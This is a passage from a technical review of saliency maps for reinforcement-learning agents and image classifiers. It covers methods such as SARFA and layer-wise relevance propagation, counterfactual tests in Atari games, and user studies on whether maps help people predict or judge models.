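Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured such changes in agents trained with four algorithms, ten agents per algorithm. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of 50 frames and used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate each object's share of relevance at successive points in training. In Breakout, relevance in all four groups first shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' play had noticeably improved. This fits the early part of the sequence that Greydanus and colleagues described.

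After that the algorithms diverged. The bricks came to receive about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN agents, which learn Q-values, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents, which train a policy and a value estimate together, as A3C does. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores collapsed, while the A2C and PPO agents' scores hardly changed. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The shares of relevance therefore matched a difference in the agents' behaviour, and a strategy read from one Breakout agent may not hold for an agent trained with another algorithm.

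Their results also suggest another interpretation of the Pong agent. In a version of Pong that they built, the agent's own paddle was the last object to gain relevance, and its relevance rose as the agent's play improved. High relevance on the paddle may therefore be a normal part of learning to play well rather than a sign of a memorised routine.

### Diagnosing weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues' agents never reached human level in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite or Enduro, and the researchers used the policy maps to look for reasons. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. For several partly trained agents, the maps were bright along the corridors and dark at the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man. Corridors look different once their dots are gone, so the researchers inferred that the agents used them to locate Ms. Pac-Man. They then examined the game's rewards and noticed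 that an agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

A person knows that being caught is bad, but Greydanus and colleagues argue that the rewards were too sparse for the agent to learn this. An agent that is caught does lose the dots it would have eaten later, but their training discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a dot 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value.

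In Frostbite, the player leaps between floating platforms. The map highlighted the final goal at the top of the screen, although the researchers thought the agent should attend to the platform it was about to land on. In the Enduro example, the map highlighted distant mountains, which the agent may have used as a landmark for steering, but not a blue car that the agent needed to avoid.

Greydanus and colleagues say that these flaws would be difficult or impossible to understand without saliency. That seems too strong for Ms. Pac-Man, since anyone watching the agent play can see that it fails to avoid ghosts, and the missing penalty can be found by checking the rewards. The map prompted someone to check them. It also led to the prediction that an agent retrained with a penalty for being caught should avoid ghosts, and that its maps should highlight the areas around them. Greydanus and colleagues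 could have tested this, but they do not report doing so.

They suggest that future work could use such insights to guide agents, but don't say how. One way would be to change the reward, which would involve using the map only once, to diagnose the problem. Another would be to mark the ghosts on the frames and train the agent to use the marked regions, which would involve using the maps throughout training.

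## Do explanations read from an agent's map survive experiment?

Greydanus and colleagues inferred strategies such as aiming and tunnelling from their maps. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that they verified the maps in only one case, the hint pixels, where they had planted the answer themselves. An inferred strategy can be wrong because the score measures something other than what led the agent to its action, or because a person infers more than the score supports. Later researchers have tested for both errors.

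### Does the score concern the chosen action?

The 2018 policy score adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions, so Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explain Your Move* that a region can score highly without having much to do with the action the agent took. They give a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the expected reward of every move by about the same amount, so the 2018 score marks it as important. The score also marks one of Black's pawns as important, because removing it makes a different move look better, even though it does not change the value of the bishop's move.

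Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), has a term for each of these problems. The specificity term turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and records how far the probability P of the chosen action falls when a region disappears:

Δp = P(chosen action) − P(chosen action with the region hidden)

If hiding the region changes every Q-value by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and Δp is 0. The relevance term leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the remaining ones and measures how much their probabilities shift. The measure is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical:

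K = 1 / (1 + KL divergence)

The region's score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low when either term is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three actions have the Q-values 2, 1 and 0, so the agent chooses the first. Hiding a region could change these values in several ways:

| Effect of hiding the region | New Q-values | 2018 score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
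| Only the chosen action falls by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| The third action rises by 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The 2018 score is lowest for the region that affects only the chosen action. SARFA ranks that region first and scores the region that affects all actions alike at zero. But its relevance term lowers the score only slightly here, from 0.39 to 0.36. Whenever Δp is much smaller than K, SARFA's score is close to 2Δp, whatever K is.

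Whether the third region deserves a lower score is also debatable. If the third action is "go right" and the region contains a ghost in the right-hand corridor, hiding the ghost makes going right attractive. The ghost is therefore a good explanation of why the agent didn't go right, but SARFA gives it a lower score because it matters mainly to an action the agent rejected.

The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the game were ten times smaller, the Q-values would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the agent would make the same choice. Lowering the chosen action's Q-value by the equivalent amount, 0.1, would then give a score of about 0.04 instead of 0.39. A SARFA map may therefore be dimmer in one game than in another only because the games award points on different scales.

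Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. SARFA agreed with the players better than the 2018 score did, and better with both terms than with either alone. This is evidence that its maps are plausible to people, but Stockfish may not choose its moves for the reasons a person would. For Atari games, Puri and colleagues offer only example pictures, in which SARFA's bright regions are smaller. They also acknowledge that a method that removes things can't show the importance of an absence, such as an empty square. The same limitation applies to the tunnel in Breakout, which is an absence of bricks.

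### A benchmark on four games

Huber and colleagues compared SARFA and the 2018 method with occlusion, LIME and RISE. They trained DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 states from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well and the other two games badly. The researchers first tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, for each method, kept the one that did best on an insertion test while taking no more than about three seconds per map.

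In the parameter randomisation test, the 2018 method's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with random ones. They then altered one part of the method at a time to find the cause. Using black circles instead of blur made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports the objection Puri and colleagues had raised using chess positions.

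This may be because of how the 2018 method calculates its maps. The output layer multiplies the activations of the last hidden layer by its weights, and the method squares the resulting changes in the outputs and adds them up. Even with random weights, larger disturbances in the hidden layer tend to produce larger totals, so the map keeps much of its pattern. The change in a single output is harder to predict from the size of the disturbance, because the weights determine whether the disturbance raises the output, lowers it or cancels out. A bright region on a 2018 map may therefore strongly affect the network's last hidden layer but have little effect on the decision.

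It is unclear how far this applies to the original study, because Huber and colleagues applied the formula to Q-values, which also include the value of the state, whereas Greydanus and colleagues applied it to a policy's logits.

For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues separated the value of the state from the choice of action. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action and also its advantage, the Q-value minus the average over all actions. With the Q-values 2, 1 and 0, the chosen action has a Q-value of 2 and an advantage of 1. If all three fall by 1, the Q-value drops to 1 but the advantage stays at 1. The test began either with a black frame or with a frame of random pixels, and a higher result is better. These are the averages for Ms. Pac-Man:

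| Map | Q-value, black start | Advantage, black start | Q-value, random start | Advantage, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black squares) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA (black circles) | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| 2018 method (blur) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (best of three versions in each column) | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
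| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method does well in every column. Occlusion is best at finding what affects the Q-value and SARFA at finding what affects the advantage, but only when the test starts from black, the colour both methods used to hide parts of the image. With a random start, both do worse than a random map. When occlusion used grey squares instead, its results reversed, with scores of 2.98 for the Q-value from a random start and 0.32 from a black one. The results also vary widely from state to state. Occlusion's score of 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

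Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at for Ms. Pac-Man highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. Both can be right, because the displayed score is a good indicator of how the game is going and so can affect the value of the state, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. They advise researchers to decide which question they are asking before choosing a method, and not to keep adjusting its settings until the maps look reasonable.

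### Forty-six claims, three with further evidence

People can read too much into a map even when the score is well chosen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for agents. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and they contained 46 claims. All 46 described bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

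Two of the three checks were by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze, so they added a pellet beside a route it had taken in training. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had before, and failed to clear them. In the third, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play several more games and found that it usually suffocated.

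Other claims would be hard to test. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. They also list the claim that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its goal.

To avoid such claims, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

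For the Breakout tunnel, this becomes the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball towards it. Stated this way, the claim is testable. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, its map should respond to a tunnel in a different place.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and had the game render the new frame, whereas blurring a ball produces a frame that the game could never show. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The change has to leave the concept being tested intact. A tunnel moved sideways is still a tunnel, but moving the player might alter several things at once.

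They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an algorithm closely related to the one Greydanus and colleagues used. They made gradient maps, maps with the 2018 blur, and object maps from the same states, producing the object maps by hiding one detected object at a time. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

In Breakout, the researchers shifted the wall of bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the agent might have been responding only to tunnels near the paddle, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The bright patch should then have reappeared at the new tunnel, but it did not. They concluded that the tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its location. They presented this result as plots and did not say how large a change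 would refute the claim.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player must cover all the passages of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide to its route. The researchers altered the display in four ways while the agent played:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
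- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the saliency of the score display stayed close to its normal course in all four conditions. Over 1,000 steps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps and from 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, since even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

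The maps were partly right. Altering the display harmed the agent's play, so the bright patch marked something the agent used. But the patch looked much the same whether the number stayed fixed or jumped around, so it could not show how the agent used the display or how much a given change would harm its play.

The last test examined whether enemies in Amidar were brighter on the saliency map when they were closer to the player. They had seemed to be, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, first in ordinary play and then after moving enemies nearer or farther away. A negative correlation would mean that nearer enemies tended to be brighter.

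| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemies moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, since its p-value is 0.35 and the sample contained 1,000 frames. So only enemy 4 was noticeably brighter at close range in the object maps.

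Atrey and colleagues overstate their result when they report no correlation for the blur maps either. In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were close, as the researchers had thought from watching. Most of this pattern disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, and only enemy 1, which supplied the most data, still showed a weak link between distance and brightness. The pattern in ordinary play may have arisen because enemies tend to come close in parts of the maze where the agent is more sensitive. For gradient maps, moving the enemies had no effect.

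### How much do these tests refute?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. Their experiments cover three hypotheses about two games, with agents trained by one algorithm, so they don't show how many of the untested claims in the survey are false. They trained their own agents, which lacked the memory that Greydanus and colleagues' agents had. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated changes to the game to work badly on agents with memory, because such agents could remember what came before. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and say their main contribution is the method.

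The tunnel test also assumes that an agent that understands tunnels will treat a scene and its mirror image alike, but training doesn't necessarily produce this symmetry. If the agent always dug on the left during training, it may have learned to send the ball to the left edge whenever bricks are missing there. A faithful map of this agent would be bright at the left-hand tunnel and dim at a tunnel on the right. The experiment is therefore evidence against the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but not against the narrower claim that it aims at the tunnel it usually digs. Atrey and colleagues also measured only the map. Recording where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel moved would have tested the claimed behaviour directly.

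Huber and colleagues also object that when a hypothesis fails, one can't tell whether the map was unfaithful or the person misread a faithful map. This matters to anyone trying to improve the maps, but less to someone who wants to know whether an agent aims at tunnels, because the answer is equally unsupported either way. Using three kinds of map helps a little, since a fault in only one kind is unlikely to produce the same failure in all three.

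An experimenter who can edit a game's state directly may not need a saliency map. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes experiments in Crafter, a survival game, in which the researchers change the player's possessions, the surroundings or both, and measure how the value estimate of an agent that has stopped learning changes. Adding a diamond should always raise the estimate if the agent has merely learned that diamonds go with reward, whereas an agent that has also learned how the game works might value the diamond only in some circumstances. A map of a single frame could show that the diamond matters, but could not distinguish these two agents.

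*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that few explanations of an agent's behavior identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues address this criticism but still use saliency maps. They cite the finding that few claims had experimental support, and calculate a number for each object instead of inspecting single frames. They then compare agents that differ in one respect, track the numbers through training, check them against behaviour and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. In the revised study, published in 2026, they also investigate what causes the differences between agents.

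Their measure uses layer-wise relevance propagation in two steps. The first step computes the relevance R_k of each unit k in the last hidden layer and keeps the units that together carry 90% of the total. The second step traces each of these units back to the image and adds up its relevance over all the pixels of an object. The object's score is the average over a fixed set of frames:

h(object) = average over frames of Σ R_k × R(object ← k)

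Suppose that in one frame two hidden units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. Half of the first unit's relevance traces back to the ball and half to the paddle, while a quarter of the second unit's traces back to the ball and three quarters to the bricks. The ball then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the paddle and the bricks score 0.3 each.

Because the formula adds up pixels, larger objects tend to score higher. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, its score was larger even before the agent had learned anything. A score of 60% for the bricks and 20% for the ball therefore doesn't show that the bricks matter three times as much. Comparing two agents on the same frames is safer, because the objects are the same size for both.

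Beylier and colleagues suspected that DQN and QR-DQN agents relied so heavily on the bricks in Breakout because of the replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which these agents learn repeatedly. They retrained the agents with buffers holding between 100 and 1,000,000 experiences. With the larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, changing the suspected cause changed both the map and the behaviour of DQN agents as predicted, which is much stronger evidence than a striking frame.

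Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with a second ball. In one version the second ball was worth no points, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. The original ball had more relevance for agents in the first version, and the new ball had more for agents in the second. They then ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference.

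One could have guessed most of this from the rewards alone. The rewards gave no reason, however, to expect agents to go for the ball that earned nothing, which they sometimes did in the trials. The profile pointed to this habit by showing that agents still gave that ball some relevance.

Rewards seem to affect what agents rely on in other settings too. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared driving agents trained with a complete reward and with a minimal one. In several scenarios, the link between the agents' attention and the level of risk was positive under one reward and negative under the other.

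In another of Beylier and colleagues' experiments, agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a screen indicated. The agents relied more on signals about the arm's position and movement than on vision. Since the buttons never moved, the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where to reach. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, and these agents gave significantly more relevance to the buttons. But the new agents also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 points compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in how much they needed to look at the buttons. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested more directly whether they had memorised the positions.

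The choice of saliency method affected the percentages more than the pattern. DQN and QR-DQN agents favoured the bricks whether Beylier and colleagues used relevance propagation, gradients, SmoothGrad or the 2018 blur. But SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share than the other methods did in A2C and PPO agents, perhaps because its noise spread from the ball and the score display into the wall. In the Pong experiments, the three alternative methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. With gradients, the difference between the groups of arm-controlling agents was no longer clearly significant. A difference that appears with all four methods therefore deserves more trust than a percentage from one, which means little by itself.

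The measure also requires someone to list the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are hard to label. The distance between the player and an enemy in Amidar has no pixels of its own, nor does the gap that makes a tunnel in Breakout. An object-level profile can show that a Breakout agent depends on the bricks, but testing whether it aims at the gap still requires moving the gap and seeing where the agent sends the ball.

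## Do maps help people predict or use a model?

A faithful map may still not help the person reading it. Researchers measure how much maps help by giving people the same task with and without them. The tasks include predicting a model's next output, deciding whether its answer is right, describing an agent's strategy, choosing between two agents, and solving a problem with the map as a hint. Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students for judgements of this kind, but their survey had no separate group without maps.

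Most of the controlled studies date from 2018 to 2022 and used models that are weak by today's standards. The 2026 studies discussed below mainly measure how people read or rate maps, not whether maps help them predict what a model will do.

### Predicting a classifier's output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a forward prediction test with 64 people from a technical background. The model was a VGG-16 network retrained to detect 20 kinds of object. Participants saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. They earned 50 pence for each correct answer.

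For each new photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones from the training set, with the network's result for each. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a map, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, beside each example. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer per participant over 14 photographs. The maps did not make participants more confident. Showing participants the network's scores for each class did not significantly change their accuracy.

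Even 60.7% is a low score. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including false alarms, so a person who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network from the examples.

Participants also overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. They predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses.

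The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for predicting the errors, 49.2% and 43.8%, in a passage about participants who had maps. If these are that group's results, the group without maps foresaw only about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses, and the maps helped almost entirely with photographs that the network got wrong. That would be surprising, because Alqaraawi and colleagues observe that the maps for missed animals highlight very little. They also caution that their design can't support conclusions about particular kinds of error.

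The maps had a much larger effect on what participants thought the network was using. When asked to list features that mattered, participants with maps named things with a location, such as legs or an outline, in 83.9% of their answers. The figure was 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned colour and background. A saliency map can't easily show that a photograph's overall contrast or brightness matters, so it may draw attention away from such causes. Participants with maps had clearly taken in what the maps showed, but this barely improved their predictions.

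### Predicting an agent's next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer, Li and colleagues tested 40 people on an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. To make the object maps, the researchers hid one object at a time and recorded how much the Q-value of the agent's chosen action fell. Each object's shading shows whether the object raises or lowers that value.

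Participants watched ten short clips, each of which stopped just before an important move, and predicted where Pac-Man would go. One group then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other saw three object maps of the same frames. The group with maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

This test compared maps with screenshots, rather than screenshots with and without maps. Participants who saw the object maps did as well as the others, even though those maps left out the maze walls and didn't show what each object was. But the maps may have hinted at the answer, because by the paper's formula, the map of the last frame explains the action the agent is about to take. Alqaraawi and colleagues had ruled out this advantage in their own study.

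The results also differed widely between clips. The screenshot group did better on one clip and the map group on two others. In one of those two, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that it would go left, and almost all of them mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down. A person who knows the game expects a player to want the cherry, but the map showed that the pellets mattered more to this agent.

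With ten clips, one or two might show a difference by chance. But a test of whether the effect of the maps varied across clips gave p = 0.005, so the variation is probably real. Iyer and colleagues suggest first finding out which situations people misjudge from screenshots alone, then testing maps on those.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation, "reward bars". They built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent's Q-value for each attack is the sum of six predictions, one for each type of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. Reward bars display these predictions separately. The maps show which properties of the objects, such as their health or whether they are friendly, affect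 a given prediction.

The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. They saw maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each decision point, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could help them predict only later decisions.

No group improved over the session, and no kind of explanation was best throughout. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. At others, the agent did something people found counter-intuitive, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its choices.

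At three decision points, people given both maps and bars did worst and people given neither did best. One participant with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while another, who had both, worked through several factors and chose the wrong target. Having both also delayed people by more than the separate delays from maps and bars combined, and people in this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

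### Describing agents and choosing between them

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues' participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). To separate the two effects, the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086). In a survey of explanations for agents, Saulières therefore credits the improvement to the reward bars.

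Maps and reward bars did draw attention to different things. The agent predicted penalties for harming its friends even when it would never attack them, a flaw left over from training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen maps.

A single map also can't show what an agent does in other situations, so Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined maps with video summaries in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had the game's normal rewards, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received a large penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched five clips of each agent. The clips were either random or chosen to show varied moments when the agent's choice of action greatly affected its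 expected reward. Half of the participants saw the clips with maps overlaid in green.

Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also looked at the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score.

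| Clips | Maps | Correct choices between agents | Average score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Showing people clips of important moments instead of random clips helped more than adding maps. With random clips, maps may have helped people choose between agents (p = 0.062), but their scores for picking objects were half as high as without maps. The statistical test could detect only improvement. A test for a decline would have given a p-value of about 0.035, so the maps may have misled people on this task. With clips of important moments, maps made almost no difference to either score.

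Maps did seem to help people describe an agent's strategy in their own words. Among people who saw clips of important moments, the average score for these descriptions was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues note that this resembles the effect of maps in Anderson and colleagues' study. Both results favor maps but narrowly miss significance, so they are weak evidence of a small benefit. Judging by the descriptions, the benefit may have come from people with maps noticing more often that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. The clips revealed the agents' goals better than the maps did.

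Most participants who had maps didn't mention them when they explained their answers. A heatmap that changes throughout a video is hard to follow, and some people did not know how to interpret it. Widely scattered highlights came from an agent that had not yet learned what was important, but several people in pilot tests thought they showed a good agent that considered everything.

### Deciding whether the model is right

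People who work with a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave this task to 320 people online. Participants saw a photograph, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 network and the network's confidence in it, and said whether the label was right. One group had only this information. Each of the other groups also had one of these aids:

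- a Grad-CAM map
- a map made with extremal perturbations, the successor to Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object and takes no account of the classifier
- the three training photographs with the predicted label that were most similar to the new photograph, according to the network's own features

The task used two sets of photographs. One came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of them everyday objects. The other showed 120 dog breeds. In each set, the network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network give a wrong label. Each participant judged 30 photographs.

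| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM maps did almost exactly as well as people shown only a confidence score. People shown the nearest examples did best, significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM maps or the eye-catching object. On dog images, no explanation beat the confidence score alone, and people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbations or nearest examples.

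Nearest examples helped on ImageNet because they let people compare the photograph with the predicted class. In one case, the network labelled a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Three pictures of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a person can see the mistake. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. With dogs, the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, so most people could not tell the two apart.

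In practice, classifiers are right more often than they were in this test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the full collections. A rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough was right for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs. People with only the confidence score were right for 84.8%, and people with heatmaps scored about six to eight points higher than the rule.

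But the heatmap of the eye-catching object also produced this gain, although it contains no information about the classifier. The maps may therefore help by directing people to the object, not by explaining the network. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that unfaithful highlighting could improve decisions.

For dogs, the confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time on the weighted photographs. People shown nearest examples reached 82.9%, but all the other groups did worse than the rule. According to the paper's abstract, attribution maps hurt the performance of human-AI teams compared with the AI alone. However, a group without maps also did worse than the AI alone, so the maps can't be the whole reason. Most participants were also less able than the network to identify dog breeds.

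Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used nearest examples averaged 76.7%. The groups were very small and neither worked without an aid, so the results show only that expertise doesn't obviously make the maps more useful.

The clearest danger is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. With adversarial dog images, maps and nearest examples both tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested heatmaps and explanations based on example images with nearly 1,000 participants. It also found that explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and that people could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

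### Using the map as a hint

The largest benefit in any of these studies comes from a task that did not require people to judge the model. Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
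|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| 2018 method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, but worse with the other two kinds. Players with maps from the 2018 method were a little faster than players without maps but solved fewer puzzles. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the solution.

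These numbers warrant caution. The paper describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, but its table shows that players solved less than half as many puzzles with them as without a map. The introduction's claims that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and saves 31% of the time don't match the table either. Puri and colleagues report no significance test for the puzzles and don't say how many attempts each percentage is based on. If the 600 attempts were spread evenly, though, each condition had about 150, and the gap of almost 16 percentage points between SARFA and no map would be hard to explain by chance.

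Even if the numbers are right, this study measured something different from the others. Each map explained the move that the chess program Stockfish would make, which was normally the solution to the puzzle. A map that highlights the three or four pieces involved in the right move is a good hint. The result shows that a focused map can pass on useful information from a strong program to a weaker player. It doesn't show that the players learned how Stockfish chooses its moves, or that they would notice if it chose badly.

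### When people like a map

Asking people for their opinion of a map is much easier than measuring how they perform with it. In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues asked for the opinions of 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students saw gradient maps from networks with ordinary training, networks trained to resist harmful changes to the input, and networks that combined this protective training with internal blurring. For each map, they rated two statements from 1 to 5: that it gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it.

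| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Most comprehensible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Protective training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Protective training with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The differences in the ratings are highly significant, so the students clearly preferred the cleaner maps. But they had no predictions to make or errors to catch, so the ratings can't show whether the maps improved their understanding.

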